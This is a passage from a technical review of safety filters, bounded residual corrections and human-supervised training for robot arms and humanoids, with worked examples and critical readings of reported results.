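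$$\nabla h\cdot v \ge -\alpha h + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\|\nabla h\|^2.$$

In the worst case, the disturbance reduces $\dot h$ by $\|\nabla h\|\,\|d\|$. Completing the square shows that the extra term makes up for all but $\varepsilon\|d\|^2/4$ of this, so

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h - \frac{\varepsilon\|d\|^2}{4}.$$

A robot that starts in the safe set can therefore leave it by at most $\varepsilon d_{\max}^2/(4\alpha)$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest disturbance. This is the barrier version of input-to-state stability, since a bounded disturbance produces a bounded violation.

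In simulation, Lee and colleagues made the robot's links 20% heavier than in the filter's model and commanded its hands to follow circles that passed through its torso. An ordinary barrier filter and a barrier condition on the accelerations each prevented about half of the collisions. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the new filter prevented all of them for $\alpha$ up to 30 per second. At 35 and above, the commands became jittery near the boundary and collisions returned, so raising $\alpha$ does not always reduce violations, even though the formula implies that it should.

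On the real robot, an operator steered the right hand towards a box. At $\varepsilon = 30$, the hand stayed in the safe set in all four trials. At $\varepsilon = 50$, it left the set in all three, by up to 8 cm. The box was only 6 cm high and the filter modelled it as a sphere with a radius of 11.5 cm, so the hand could leave the set by 8 cm without touching the box. If the disturbance and $\alpha$ were the same in both tests, the formula would still allow the hand to leave the set by almost 5 cm at $\varepsilon = 30$. The evidence that $\varepsilon = 30$ is safe therefore comes from the four trials, and four successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 50%.

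Both systems had to know where the obstacles were, and TOCABI used printed markers to locate the box. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) instead builds its constraints from the data of a depth camera on the robot, which a person controls remotely. The operator can exclude one object from the constraints, because the filter would otherwise stop the robot from touching the switch it has to operate.

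A barrier can also act further from the motors. *Chasing Autonomy* (2026) places one in a planner that uses a map from laser scans and sends velocity commands to a learned running controller on a G1. The planner depends on the controller to follow those velocities. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses a barrier filter only during training, so its humanoid climbs stairs with no check on its commands at run time.

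Comparing filters fairly requires testing each one with the same obstacles and routes. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) generates ten random layouts with a bin in the robot's way and reuses them for every filter on a real G1. It records successes, collisions, how often the filter acts, the robot's speed and its smallest distance to the bin. The last three measurements matter because a filter that hardly lets the robot move will also prevent collisions.

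### The order of operations and the motor limits

The last opportunity to make a command safe is just before it reaches the motors, so the order of processing matters. A suitable order is:

1. Bound the learned correction.
2. Apply the gate. If the gate can multiply the correction by more than 1, enforce the bound again.
3. Add the correction to the baseline's command.
4. Convert the combined command to torque if it is a joint position target, and filter it with the motor limits included as constraints.
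5. Apply the motor limits again as a backstop, which should change nothing.

If the filter does not account for the motor limits, clipping its output afterward can make the torque unsafe. Suppose the torques at two joints must satisfy $b\cdot\tau \le c$ with $b = (1, 1)$ and $c = -8$, and the combined torque is $(0, 0)$. The projection formula gives $(-4, -4)$. If the first motor can deliver only 3 N·m, clipping changes this to $(-3, -4)$, whose sum of −7 violates the condition. A filter with the limits as constraints would have chosen $(-3, -5)$, provided the second motor can deliver 5 N·m. If that motor is limited to 4 N·m, no safe torque exists within the limits. The software should then report this and start a fallback instead of sending the clipped torque as if it were safe.

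Motor limits also determine how early a robot has to brake. When a hand approaches an obstacle at the fastest speed the barrier condition allows, it must decelerate at $\alpha$ times its speed. At 1 m/s and $\alpha = 20$ per second, the hand may come within 5 cm before it has to slow down, but it must then decelerate at 20 m/s². If the motors can manage only 5 m/s², the hand needs 10 cm to stop and will hit the obstacle, although it satisfied the condition until the last 5 cm. With $\alpha = 5$ per second, braking starts 20 cm away and requires no more than 5 m/s². Thumm and Althoff avoid this problem by planning every stop within the manufacturer's acceleration limits before the arm needs it.

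Morton and colleagues put the torque limits inside their filter and allow the barrier condition to be violated, at a high penalty, when no torque within the limits satisfies it. The filter therefore always produces a command but, as they point out, loses its formal guarantee. *Can I join you?* (2026), which repositions a group of humanoid robots among obstacles, keeps both the barrier conditions and the acceleration limits strict, but still describes its filter as "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee of collision-free behavior". The controller that Lee and colleagues used on TOCABI accounts for the equations of motion and the contact limits when calculating torques, but does not limit each motor's torque. A demanding avoidance movement could therefore require more torque than a motor can deliver.

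Smoothing the command after the filter, like clipping it, sends the motors a torque that the filter hasn't checked. A PD law that runs after the filter does the same. The G1 accepts joint position targets, so Morton and colleagues convert each safe torque back into a target, but that target gives the right torque only at the moment of conversion. With a gain of 100 N·m per radian and a joint turning at 1 radian per second, the torque drifts by 2 N·m in 20 ms, but by only 0.1 N·m in 1 ms. This is a good reason to run the filter much faster than the learned controller, which updates 50 times a second on this robot.

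Any part of the baseline that uses the final torque must also receive it from the filter. If a designer added a filter to Kim and colleagues' six-joint arm but gave the arm's disturbance observer the unfiltered torque, the observer would treat the filter's change as an outside disturbance, and the baseline would act to cancel it.

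## Training the correction within its limits

Training has the same requirement as the disturbance observer: it needs a record of the torque that the motors received, not the torque that the network requested. This is the last step in a procedure for training a correction inside the limits that will apply in use:

1. Freeze the baseline.
2. Start the correction at zero.
3. Fit the estimate of future reward before using it to change the correction.
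4. Apply the bound, gate and filter during training exactly as in use.
5. Store the command that the robot executed.

Researchers have tested the second step directly, and there is some evidence for the fourth. The argument for the other steps comes mainly from how the training algorithms work.

### What goes wrong when a step is missing

If the baseline keeps learning alongside the correction, earlier push and load test results no longer apply, and setting the correction to zero no longer restores a known controller. Freezing the baseline avoids these problems but limits what the corrected policy can learn. Ankile and colleagues note that their corrected policy stays close to what the baseline can already do and can't learn a fundamentally different strategy. They suggest training the improved behaviour back into the baseline later. This creates a new baseline, so the designer has to measure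 its margin again.

A network with random starting weights adds an arbitrary correction from the first step. Iavorskaia and colleagues avoided this by initializing the last layer to zero, as Silver and colleagues had done. On the easy peg task, training converged at 100% success after 8 minutes. With a random start it took 16 minutes, and the person had to take over somewhat more often early on. Even with a zero start, the first movements differ from the baseline's if the algorithm explores by adding random noise, so the bound has to apply to the correction with the noise included.

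The third step concerns the value network $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after command $a$ in state $s$. Training moves the correction in whichever direction increases $Q$. Before $Q$ is trained, that direction is arbitrary, so even a correction that starts at zero can reach its bound within a few updates without any evidence that the change helps. Ankile and colleagues reduce this risk by first collecting data from the baseline with random noise added to its commands, and then updating $Q$ two to eight times for each update of the correction. Without noise, a baseline that always gives the same command in the same state provides no evidence about the alternatives. A stricter version would train only $Q$ until its predictions match the observed rewards. Ankile and colleagues did not test the effect of omitting these precautions, but a poor $Q$ would cause an early drop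 in performance like the one Silver and colleagues observed in 2018.

If the limits apply only after training, the network has learned to rely on corrections it can no longer make. For example, a network that learned to stop a slipping part with 6 N·m has not been trained to do so with 3 N·m. Cirrincione and Fagiolini simulated a two-joint arm, and their results give an idea of how much this mismatch can worsen tracking. With the filter set as in training, the tracking error was 53% below the baseline's under normal friction and 48% below it under high friction. When they tested the same trained controller with a filter that required the Lyapunov function to fall about twice as fast, the improvements shrank to the 41% and 24% of the earlier comparison. They attribute the difference to the filter settings. Smoothing also has to be consistent, so Kim and colleagues smooth the network's output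 in training as well as on the robot.

The fifth step keeps $Q$ from attributing outcomes to actions the robot never took. In the earlier example, the safety filter changed a request for $(5, 1)$ N·m to $(2, 1)$ N·m. If the training data record $(5, 1)$, $Q$ learns that 5 N·m at the first joint was harmless, although the motor delivered no more than 2 N·m. The network may then request 5 N·m in a similar state where the filter does not act, and the motor will deliver it. Cirrincione and Fagiolini store the filtered torque. Ankile and colleagues store the sum sent to the robot, along with the baseline's part of it.

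The limits also belong in the calculation that trains $Q$. The usual target is the reward $r$ plus the estimated value of the next command, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ just below 1:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q\big(s',\,F(s',\,a'_{\text{base}} + a'_{\text{res}})\big).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $F$ is the combined effect of the bound, gate and filter on the command. Without $F$, training would evaluate commands the robot never executes. Value networks often overestimate unfamiliar commands, and the correction then drifts towards them. Ankile and colleagues found that normalising the signals inside $Q$ was crucial to limiting this overestimation.

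Some algorithms also need the requested command. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common choice for training in simulation, calculates how likely the network was to choose each command, which makes sense only for the network's own output, so it is best to store both commands and label them clearly.

Even with correct records, an active filter hides part of the lesson. A small change in the requested torque reaches the motors only after multiplication by

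$$I - \frac{b\,b^\top}{\|b\|^2},$$

where $b$ is the direction in which torque raises the Lyapunov function. With $b = (2, 0)$, this matrix removes any change at the first joint. Requests for 5 and 50 N·m produce the same movement and the same task reward, so the network has no reason to ask for less. A penalty on the size of the filter's change gives it one.

### ResFiT: training on a humanoid with 29 joints

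Ankile and colleagues published the ResFiT (residual fine-tuning) method in September 2025. Its baseline network plans a series of joint targets from camera images, 870 numbers at a time. The correction adjusts only the current 29 targets, so it has far less to learn and can react at every step.

Training on a real robot also requires an algorithm that reuses old data. In a simulated task of putting a lid on a box, ResFiT converged after 200,000 steps, whereas PPO needed 40 million. At the simulator's 20 steps per second, ResFiT needed less than three hours of movement and PPO needed 23 days. ResFiT drew half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from new attempts. About four network updates per new step gave most of the benefit.

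On the real robot, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for anything else:

| Task | Demonstrations for the baseline | Training attempts | Robot data | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a woolly ball in a tote | about 1,000 | 134 | 15 min | 14% | 64% |
| Pass a soft package between hands, then put it in a tote | about 900 | 343 | 76 min | 23% | 64% |

The times include only the robot's movement, not the resets a person made after every attempt or the network updates, which took longer than collecting the data. The researchers tested both policies from the same starting arrangement under random labels and revealed which was which only afterwards. This guards against evaluator bias and changes in lighting, so the gains are more convincing than they would be from a simple before-and-after test.

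The wrist force limits and self-collision check protected the robot, and a person supervised the training. For the hardware tests, the researchers report task success but not contact forces or how often a limit or check stopped a movement. A policy that squeezed the package much harder than the baseline, but within the force limits, would therefore look as good in these results as a gentle one.

### Res-HIL: training with a person ready to take over

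Res-HIL (Iavorskaia and colleagues, September 2026) uses a human operator's judgement as both a safeguard and training data. The operator took over when a movement was likely to cause failure, damage or an unrecoverable departure from the task, and returned control once the robot could recover on its own.

Each intervention supplies a direct example for the correction, the difference between the person's command and the baseline's:

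$$a^{*}_{\text{res}} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{base}}.$$

Res-HIL has no hard bound on the correction, so this target can be any size. If the correction is bounded, the same limit should be applied to the target. Otherwise, training keeps pushing the correction toward values that the software blocks.

An intervention also lowers the reward of the three commands before it, by 0.05 for the most recent, 0.03 for the next and 0.018 for the earliest. At seven commands per second, these cover the 0.43 seconds before the person stepped in. Only the first two interventions in an attempt count, so the penalties add up to at most 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success. Without such a cap, a policy might earn the most reward by avoiding anything that could lead to an intervention, even if that meant not attempting the task.

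Both uses of the interventions mattered on the easy peg task. Without the penalties, the robot reached 92% after 30 minutes but still needed frequent help. Without the direct examples, it reached only 20%, so much of the improvement came from imitating the person.

The comparison with other ways of training a correction is a warning. In the table, the "plain correction" combines residual learning and human takeovers but leaves out the zero start, the penalties and the direct examples. Each number is a success rate in per cent over 50 starting positions, averaged over three training runs:

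| Task | Baseline, 20 demonstrations | Plain correction | Res-HIL | Baseline, 100 demonstrations | ResFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36 | 24 | 100 | 84 | 4 |
| Peg, hard | 28 | 12 | 96 | 60 | 0 |
| Lid insertion | 44 | 12 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Cable, two cameras | 46 | 0 | 88 | 80 | 0 |
| Cable, three cameras | 70 | 0 | 100 | 92 | 0 |

The plain correction and ResFiT both made their baselines worse on every task, and ResFiT took its baseline from 92% to zero on one task. A correction can therefore ruin a good baseline even when that baseline is frozen. A competing group produced these ResFiT figures with 20 to 45 minutes of training per task, and more time or different settings might have helped. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the gains on the humanoid, and a designer should expect results to vary a great deal between setups.

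The lid task also shows how a success rate can hide damage. HIL-SERL, an earlier method that learns the whole task with human help, scored 84%. It would have scored 100% if the researchers had counted attempts in which the robot pushed the lid straight through the opening, which can damage the parts.

Iavorskaia and colleagues measured success, the duration of successful attempts and the share of time under human control. The last comes closest to measuring safety. It approached zero on the easy peg task but stayed elevated for longer on the hard one. However, it doesn't distinguish takeovers that prevented damage from those that only saved a failing attempt, or show what the robot would have done if the person had reacted too late.

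### A bound that prevented a collapse

Limits on the correction can help the network learn as well as protect the robot. Kim and colleagues trained the correction for their six-joint arm in simulation, with and without the bound they had derived from input-to-state stability. Training moved to a stage with faster disturbances and heavier payloads when the correction left less than 75% of the disturbance that the observer alone would have left, and went back a stage when it left more than 92%.

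Without the bound, the reward collapsed during training and took tens of iterations to recover. The bound prevented this collapse, raised the final reward, and led to a correction that cancelled more of the disturbance. Kim and colleagues explain that early random corrections caused extreme episodes, which skewed the training. The bound kept those episodes out of the data.

This agrees with what *Policy Decorator* found, that unbounded exploration ruins precise tasks. Kim and colleagues did not compare their bound with a constant limit, which might have prevented the collapse just as well, so the result doesn't show that the bound has to come from a stability analysis. One collapse also gives little idea of how often unbounded training would fail.

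Because the bound is zero at small tracking errors, training needs disturbances large enough to make it nonzero. Otherwise, the network has little opportunity to learn to cancel them.

### How often the filter steps in

A filter that acts often during training is a sign that the correction keeps asking for torques outside the limits. Cirrincione and Fagiolini recorded this in several simulated runs:

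| Run | Steps on which the filter acted | Correction (N·m) | Tracking error (radians) | Baseline's error (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, no friction or payload | about 9% | – | 0.409 | 0.531 |
| Seven-joint arm, fresh start | 36% | 1.2 | 0.165 | 0.162 |
| Seven-joint arm, same reward, resumed from an earlier run | 71% | 2.6 | 0.178 | 0.162 |
| Seven-joint arm, nine other variants, resumed | about 70% | – | 0.178–0.186 | 0.162 |

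The seven-joint arm is a model of the Franka Panda. Its baseline had an exact model of the arm's dynamics, so the correction had almost nothing to improve, and tracking was slightly worse with it. The 36% figure comes from the last ten of 40 training episodes. At that rate, the filter is again working as an additional controller.

In the resumed runs, the filter acted twice as often and the error was 10–15% above the baseline's. In the resumed run with the same reward, the correction was more than twice as large as after a fresh start, but the filter removed more of it and tracking was worse.

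Cirrincione and Fagiolini blame the reused Lyapunov function, or *certificate*. Half the weight in its training goes to states the robot visited under the current or earlier versions of the policy, so it adapts to how that policy moves. When a new reward favours different movements, the old certificate may classify them as unsafe. The filter then blocks them, so the robot collects little data that could correct the certificate. Seven changes to the reward, one to the friction and one to the mass in the baseline's model did not break this cycle, but starting afresh did. They recommend retraining the certificate from scratch whenever the reward or the task changes.

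The best evidence for this explanation is the run that had the same reward as the successful run but a different starting point. But it reused both the old correction network and the old certificate, so either could have caused the problem. Two more runs, each reusing only one of them, would settle the question. Until then, it is sensible to restart both. The new starting point need not be random, since their procedure begins by fitting the certificate to a hand-derived Lyapunov function.

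A follow-up paper, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026), attributes the rate of about 70% to training the policy and the filter as adversaries. Both explanations can hold if the policy and filter had already settled into working against each other in the earlier run and the resumed runs inherited that behavior. The follow-up trains a network to adjust the baseline's gains instead of adding torque, and argues that the filter should stop intervening once training has found the best policy that always satisfies the Lyapunov condition.

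That is true almost by definition, since such a policy never gives the filter anything to correct. For unfinished training, the follow-up claims that the filter's activity is at most a constant times the policy's average distance from the permitted commands. This cannot hold in general, because if every command is slightly over the limit, the average distance is tiny but the filter acts at every step. A training log should therefore record how much the filter changes each command as well as how often it acts. Frequent changes are fairly harmless if they are tiny, but large ones mean the network has not learned the limits.

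Cirrincione and Fagiolini's method penalises violations of the Lyapunov condition, which is meant to teach the network those limits. However, the code listing in their first paper calculates the violation after the filter has removed it, then treats the result as a constant when updating the policy, so the penalty as written can't discourage unsafe requests. They logged violations well above zero, so the experiments may have used different code, but anyone who copies the listing should correct this.

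### A reward that teaches the robot to stand still

Safety penalties can also work too well. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a G1 robot to carry out written commands such as walking forward or jumping. A large frozen network turns the command and the robot's recent motion into a series of joint targets. A small network then corrects the targets at every step, 50 times a second, with its output multiplied by 0.02.

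The reward for the correction included 100 points when the frozen network judged the command complete, and a smaller amount at each step for keeping the joints close to the intended motion. A fall cost 100 points. The researchers removed each of the two task rewards in turn and tested the results in simulation with varied physics and random pushes:

| Version | Stayed upright | Movement matched the command |
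|---|---|---|
| Frozen network alone | 95.44% | 31.5% |
| With correction, full reward | 99.11% | 39.2% |
| Without the reward for completion | 99.78% | 25.5% |
| Without the reward for following the motion | 99.89% | 8.6% |

The last column shows how often a separate network, trained to match movements with descriptions, ranked the correct match first. With the full reward, the correction improved both measures. When either task reward was removed, the robot fell even less often but followed its commands worse than it did without any correction. Wang and colleagues observed that it tended to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling.

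The paper's text and results conflict on which missing reward did more harm. The text attributes the standing robot to removing the completion reward and describes the other case as milder, but the numbers show the opposite. The labels may be swapped in one of them. In both, the correction became too cautious when either reward was missing.

The reward can favor standing still over attempting a jump. A separate term gives up to 2 points per step for keeping the correction small, whether or not the robot follows its command. With a discount factor of 0.99, these points can total 200. A robot that stands still without falling keeps receiving them indefinitely, while one that attempts a jump risks losing 100 points and all later reward.

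A correction scaled to 2% can stop a humanoid from moving. Scaling does not bound the correction, so a network output of 50 still becomes a correction of 1. Small corrections can also have large indirect effects, because the frozen network computes its next targets from the robot's recent motion. If the correction holds back the start of a step, the frozen network's input shows a standing robot, and it may output targets that keep the robot standing.

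The problem would not have shown up in this test's success measure, because a run counts as a success if the robot stays up until the command ends or time runs out. A simple extra check is to run the same commands with and without the correction and compare how far the robot and its joints move.

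## How the limits hold up when conditions change

The two-joint arm that Cirrincione and Fagiolini simulated has links that are 1 m long and weigh 1 kg each, and its learned correction is limited to 10 N·m at each joint. If the mass is spread evenly along the link, holding the forearm horizontal takes 4.9 N·m with an empty gripper and 19.6 N·m with a 1.5 kg load. The limit is therefore about twice the torque needed to hold the empty forearm, but only half of that needed to hold the loaded one. If the upper arm stays still, 10 N·m also accelerates the empty forearm more than five times as fast as the loaded one. The effect of a bad correction therefore depends on the load, even though the software enforces the same limit.

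### What each kind of change breaks

A change in the robot's *dynamics*, such as a heavier load or a weaker motor, changes the baseline's stability margin. Suppose the 50 kg humanoid from the pendulum example holds a 5 kg load 30 cm in front of its centre of mass. The combined centre of mass moves 2.7 cm forward, leaving 7.3 cm of the 10 cm range through which the foot can move the centre of pressure. A correction that can shift the centre of pressure by 2 cm then uses up 27% of the margin instead of 20%. If there is a safety filter, its model is also wrong, because it still describes the robot without the load.

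A change in sensing breaks any limit that depends on a measurement. Kim and colleagues' bound on the learned correction for their six-joint arm grows with the measured tracking error. If an encoder slips so that a joint on target appears to be 0.3 radians off, the bound allows 1.5 N·m when it should allow none, and the baseline also drives the joint away from its target. A slower sensor reduces the balance error a humanoid can recover from. The uncorrected error grows by 18% in 50 ms, so if the baseline reacts 50 ms later, the largest error from which the robot can recover without taking a step falls from 10 cm to 8.5 cm.

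A new *task or contact* changes the force that a bounded movement produces. In the earlier impact example, the hand hit a hard surface with a peak force of about 32 N. At the same speed, the peak is 10 N on a surface a tenth as stiff, even though the limit on how far the correction can shift the hand's target is the same.

Finally, the correction itself can cause a shift by moving the robot into states the learned baseline was not trained on. In the one-line gripper example, the baseline halved the error at each step, so a worst-case correction of 0.1 mm could hold the gripper at most 0.2 mm off target. Now suppose the baseline is a network trained on errors of up to 0.15 mm. It still halves those errors, but removes only 5% of any larger error per step. The worst-case correction raises the error to 0.1, 0.15 and then 0.175 mm, which is beyond the training range. The error then climbs towards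 2 mm, ten times the original limit, even though the robot and its surroundings have not changed.

Most of the evidence from robots concerns changes in dynamics, particularly in payload, friction and motor strength.

### Payloads, vibration and motor faults on arms

Cirrincione and Fagiolini tested their full controller, with the learned correction and the Lyapunov filter, at eight payloads and two levels of friction. The table gives the tracking error in radians, averaged over five random seeds:

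| Payload (kg) | Baseline, normal friction | Full controller, normal friction | Baseline, five times the friction | Full controller, five times the friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 22.103 | 0.465 | 0.584 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 3.602 | 0.400 | 0.917 |
| 0.4 | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.405 | 0.209 |
| 0.6 | 0.459 | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| 0.8 | 0.518 | 0.637 | 0.467 | 0.650 |
| 1.0 | 0.575 | 0.723 | 0.544 | 0.748 |
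| 1.2 | 0.626 | 0.794 | 0.581 | 0.791 |
| 1.5 | 0.689 | 0.879 | 0.646 | 0.861 |

At 0.4 kg, the full controller cut the error by about half. At 0.8 kg and above, its error was 23 to 28% higher than the baseline's under normal friction, and 33 to 39% higher under high friction. With an empty gripper and normal friction, the error reached 22.1 radians, or about three and a half full turns, although the target motion moves each joint by no more than half a radian.

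Every payload in the table lies inside or on the edge of one of the five payload bands used in training, which were centred on 0, 0.35, 0.75, 1.1 and 1.5 kg and extended 0.15 kg to either side. Training therefore included an empty gripper.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace the failure at zero payload mainly to the very large torques that the filter can add where torque has little effect on the Lyapunov function. The 10 N·m limit applies before the filter, so it could not cap these torques. High friction kept the error to 0.584 radians, probably by taking energy out of the swings.

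They attribute the poor tracking with heavy loads to too little training. The controller they tested came from episode 49, after about four minutes of simulated motion split across five payload bands and two levels of friction. They also suggest that the correction specialised in payloads near 0.4 kg because this was the centre of the training distribution. But the centres of the five bands average 0.74 kg, so this explanation doesn't fit the sampling they describe.

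An earlier version of the controller, trained on payloads spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 kg, had almost the opposite pattern. Its error was 17% below the baseline's with an empty gripper and 11% below at 0.2 kg. The error was 33% above the baseline's at 0.8 kg, still within the training range, and 26% above at 2 kg, far outside it. Being within the training range was therefore a poor predictor of whether the correction would help.

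For a 0.2 kg payload under high friction, Cirrincione and Fagiolini report an error of 0.272 radians in the text, a 32% improvement, but 0.917 radians in the table, more than twice the baseline's error. Even if the text is correct, the table lists an error of 3.602 radians at the same payload under normal friction, which contradicts their summary of substantial gains between 0.2 and 0.6 kg. They also write that the arm never lost tracking in 80 runs at 0.4 kg and above, but 80 is the total for all eight payloads, and only 60 of those runs were at 0.4 kg or more.

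Kim and colleagues had a better result with a disturbance that was absent from training. They mounted the base of the real arm on rails and used a crank to shake it 2.5 times a second, with accelerations of up to 10.8 m/s², slightly more than gravity. Without retraining, the correction reduced the error along a circular path by 38.0%, from 16.06 to 9.96 mm.

Shaking the base was a new source of disturbance, but it produces a regular back-and-forth torque at each joint, and training had included such torques at 0.2 to 2.5 cycles per second. As Kim and colleagues point out, the main part of the shaking was at the top of this range. It was too fast for the baseline's disturbance observer to cancel. A weaker part, at 5 cycles per second, was outside the range. The test therefore shows that the correction can handle a new cause of a known kind of torque, which is useful, but an unfamiliar kind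 of disturbance would be a harder test.

The test also doesn't show that the stability guarantee covers such shaking of the base. At the peak acceleration, each kilogram of the arm 30 cm from a joint can produce a torque of 3.2 N·m there, roughly 270 times the uncancelled disturbance the proof allows. The arm tracked well because the correction worked, and the test did not check what a faulty correction would have done during the shaking.

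The size of the improvement also depends on the path. With a 500 g weight and an added regular torque, the correction reduced the real arm's error by 27.8% on a circle but only 16.7% on a figure-eight, over ten trials each.

The hardware evidence in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* is weaker. Jayasinghe and colleagues tested two faults on a real ViperX arm at three levels of severity. The largest reported reduction in recovery time came when they altered how strongly the motors responded to commands. With the gated correction, the average time to regain half of the lost performance fell by 19.5%, from 498 to 401 steps over ten trials. The standard deviations were 244 and 186 steps, so a difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time if the correction had no effect. When the motors ignored small commands, the time fell only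 from 556 to 528 steps.

### Faster recovery on legged robots

Jayasinghe and colleagues also tested the gated correction on simulations of Cassie, a two-legged robot without arms, and the Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 motorised joints. They changed the mass or friction while the robot was walking and measured the steps until it regained half of the lost reward, averaged over 30 trials:

| Robot and change | Frozen policy alone | With correction |
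|---|---|---|
| Cassie, 15% more mass | 1,351 | 601 |
| Cassie, 40% more friction | 2,800 | 142 |
| H1, 15% more mass | 298 | 116 |
| H1, 30% more friction | 465 | 373 |

The abstract gives smaller reductions, of up to 48% for Cassie and 30% for the H1, which do not match these figures.

The correction clearly sped up recovery, but the changes were mild. After either change, the H1's frozen policy eventually earned about 106% of its normal reward without the correction. Both friction tests gave the feet more grip, so success in them is little evidence of how the robot would do on a slippery floor, where it is more likely to fall.

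In one of the harder tests on the four-legged Go1, the motors lost 24% of their strength. The frozen policy kept only 43% of its normal reward, and the correction raised this to 67%. PEARL, a method that trains a policy under varied dynamics and infers the current conditions from recent experience, kept 91%. The correction did better than PEARL when the robot became heavier or the floor grippier, but a correction that learns while the robot runs does not replace training under varied conditions.

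Jayasinghe and colleagues also changed two conditions at once, either mass and friction or motor strength and friction. The correction did not increase the number of crashes when the changes were mild. When they were severe, both controllers came close to failing, although the correction reduced crashes under changes in motor strength and friction.

The most useful finding for safety comes from a test that varied the Go1's motor strength. With or without the correction, the robot stayed close to its normal gait after a mild change and after one near the limit, but failed after the most severe one. The correction helped it settle faster where the baseline already coped, but did not extend the limit beyond which the baseline fails. This is plausible for a gate that weakens any opposition to the baseline, since the baseline's own commands may be the problem beyond that limit. However, three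 levels of severity can't locate the limit precisely, and the reduction in crashes under the severe combination suggests that a small extension is possible.

### Counting failures on humanoids

A learned correction can help a humanoid recover from pushes that defeat its baseline controller if the correction was trained on similar pushes. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, searched for pushes that made a frozen controller fail. For each push, they learned a short correction and a rule for when to start it. They used two simulated humanoids, a G1 and a model that follows recorded human motion, with two motions each.

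On the G1, each correction lasted 0.4 seconds and was limited in both size and rate of change, so it needed at least six control steps to reach full size. In one motion, the two pushes used for training delivered 79 and 91 N·s, each over a tenth of a second, for average forces of about 790 and 910 N. Li and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the robot's trunk dropped below 35 cm or leaned by more than about 75°.

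The test for the other humanoid was stricter, since the robot had to finish its motion and return close to the recording. Even without a push, the frozen controller managed this for only 10 of 115 recorded motions. Counting falls alone can overstate recovery, because a robot can stay upright without ever returning to the motion it was meant to follow.

Across 192 pushes withheld from training, the corrections added 62 recoveries and lost none of the frozen controller's successes. The rule for starting a correction had to reject every state in a stored set of successful runs, so the correction never starts during those runs and a deterministic simulator reproduces them exactly. Without this restriction, the controller recovered from 33 more of the withheld pushes, but it failed on 11 that the restricted controller had handled and in eight of the stored runs.

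The pushes withheld from training were close to the ones used in it. For the humanoid that follows recorded human motion, they differed by at most two control steps in timing and 2° in direction, and their range of strengths was similarly small. Mass, friction and motors stayed the same. The results of Li and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Jayasinghe and colleagues. Corrections trained on known failures let the robot survive more situations close to those failures, but a correction that learned after an unknown change did not clearly help it survive more. The 62 added recoveries depend on the correction, as does walking on rough ground in *Residual MPC*.

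### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Some gates and filters use a threshold set from recorded data. *Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing this threshold so that it comes with a guarantee. The designer records $n$ errors of a model, sorts them by size and takes the error at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold $q$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it and the brackets mean rounding up. With 500 errors and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 451st smallest. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the order, so it stays at or below $q$ with a probability of at least 90%. The argument doesn't require any particular shape of distribution.

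Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, state what remains of this guarantee after a shift. They measure the shift by the total variation distance $\epsilon$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. One such event is that the error stays at or below the threshold, so its probability can fall by at most $\epsilon$:

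$$P(\text{error} \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha - \epsilon.$$

For example, suppose a model's error is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 mm during calibration. With plenty of data and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is about 0.9 mm. A new payload then adds 0.5 mm to every error, so errors range from 0.5 to 1.5 mm. Half of the new errors are larger than any in the old range, which makes $\epsilon = 0.5$ and lowers the guarantee from 90% to 40%. In this case, exactly 40% of the new errors stay below the threshold. If the payload added 1 mm, $\epsilon$ would be 1 and there would be no guarantee.

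The designer rarely knows $\epsilon$ in advance. Zhou and colleagues list it as an assumption and did not estimate it. Estimating it requires data from the new conditions, and a designer with enough of that data could usually recalibrate instead.

The guarantee also applies to a single step, while safety depends on the whole run. Zhou and colleagues tested their filter on simulated cars whose frozen policies had to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. In one set of tests, the error stayed within the threshold on 97% of separately sampled steps, but exceeded it at least once in each of the 120 full episodes. The filter's model assumed that the car ahead would keep its speed. When that car braked at 4 m/s², its speed fell by 0.4 m/s in one 0.1-second step, far more than the threshold of about 0.09. About 97% of the errors above the threshold occurred while the car ahead was braking or speeding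 up. High average coverage can therefore hide errors that cluster at the most dangerous moments, which for a robot might be when a foot lands or a hand touches something.

The calibrated margin still helped, raising the number of safe episodes from 1,993 to 2,102 out of 2,400 with everything else unchanged. In another comparison of the same size, a filter that also updated its margin and its choice of car models during the run kept 2,262 episodes safe. A filter that required safety under all eight car models at once kept 2,375 safe, but took longer to compute. If a designer can list the likely changes, guarding against all of them may still be the safer choice. These tests gave the filters the exact state of both cars, so they don't show how well a calibrated margin works when sensing is poor.

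### A margin that changes the data behind it

To calibrate a safety filter, the designer measures the model's errors under one controller and builds in a margin to cover them. The filter then changes how the robot moves, and the model may be less accurate for the new movements, so the margin may be too small.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an extreme example. A state $x$ starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. The filter's model is $\dot x = u$, but the real system follows

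$$\dot x = -(1+x)\,u,$$

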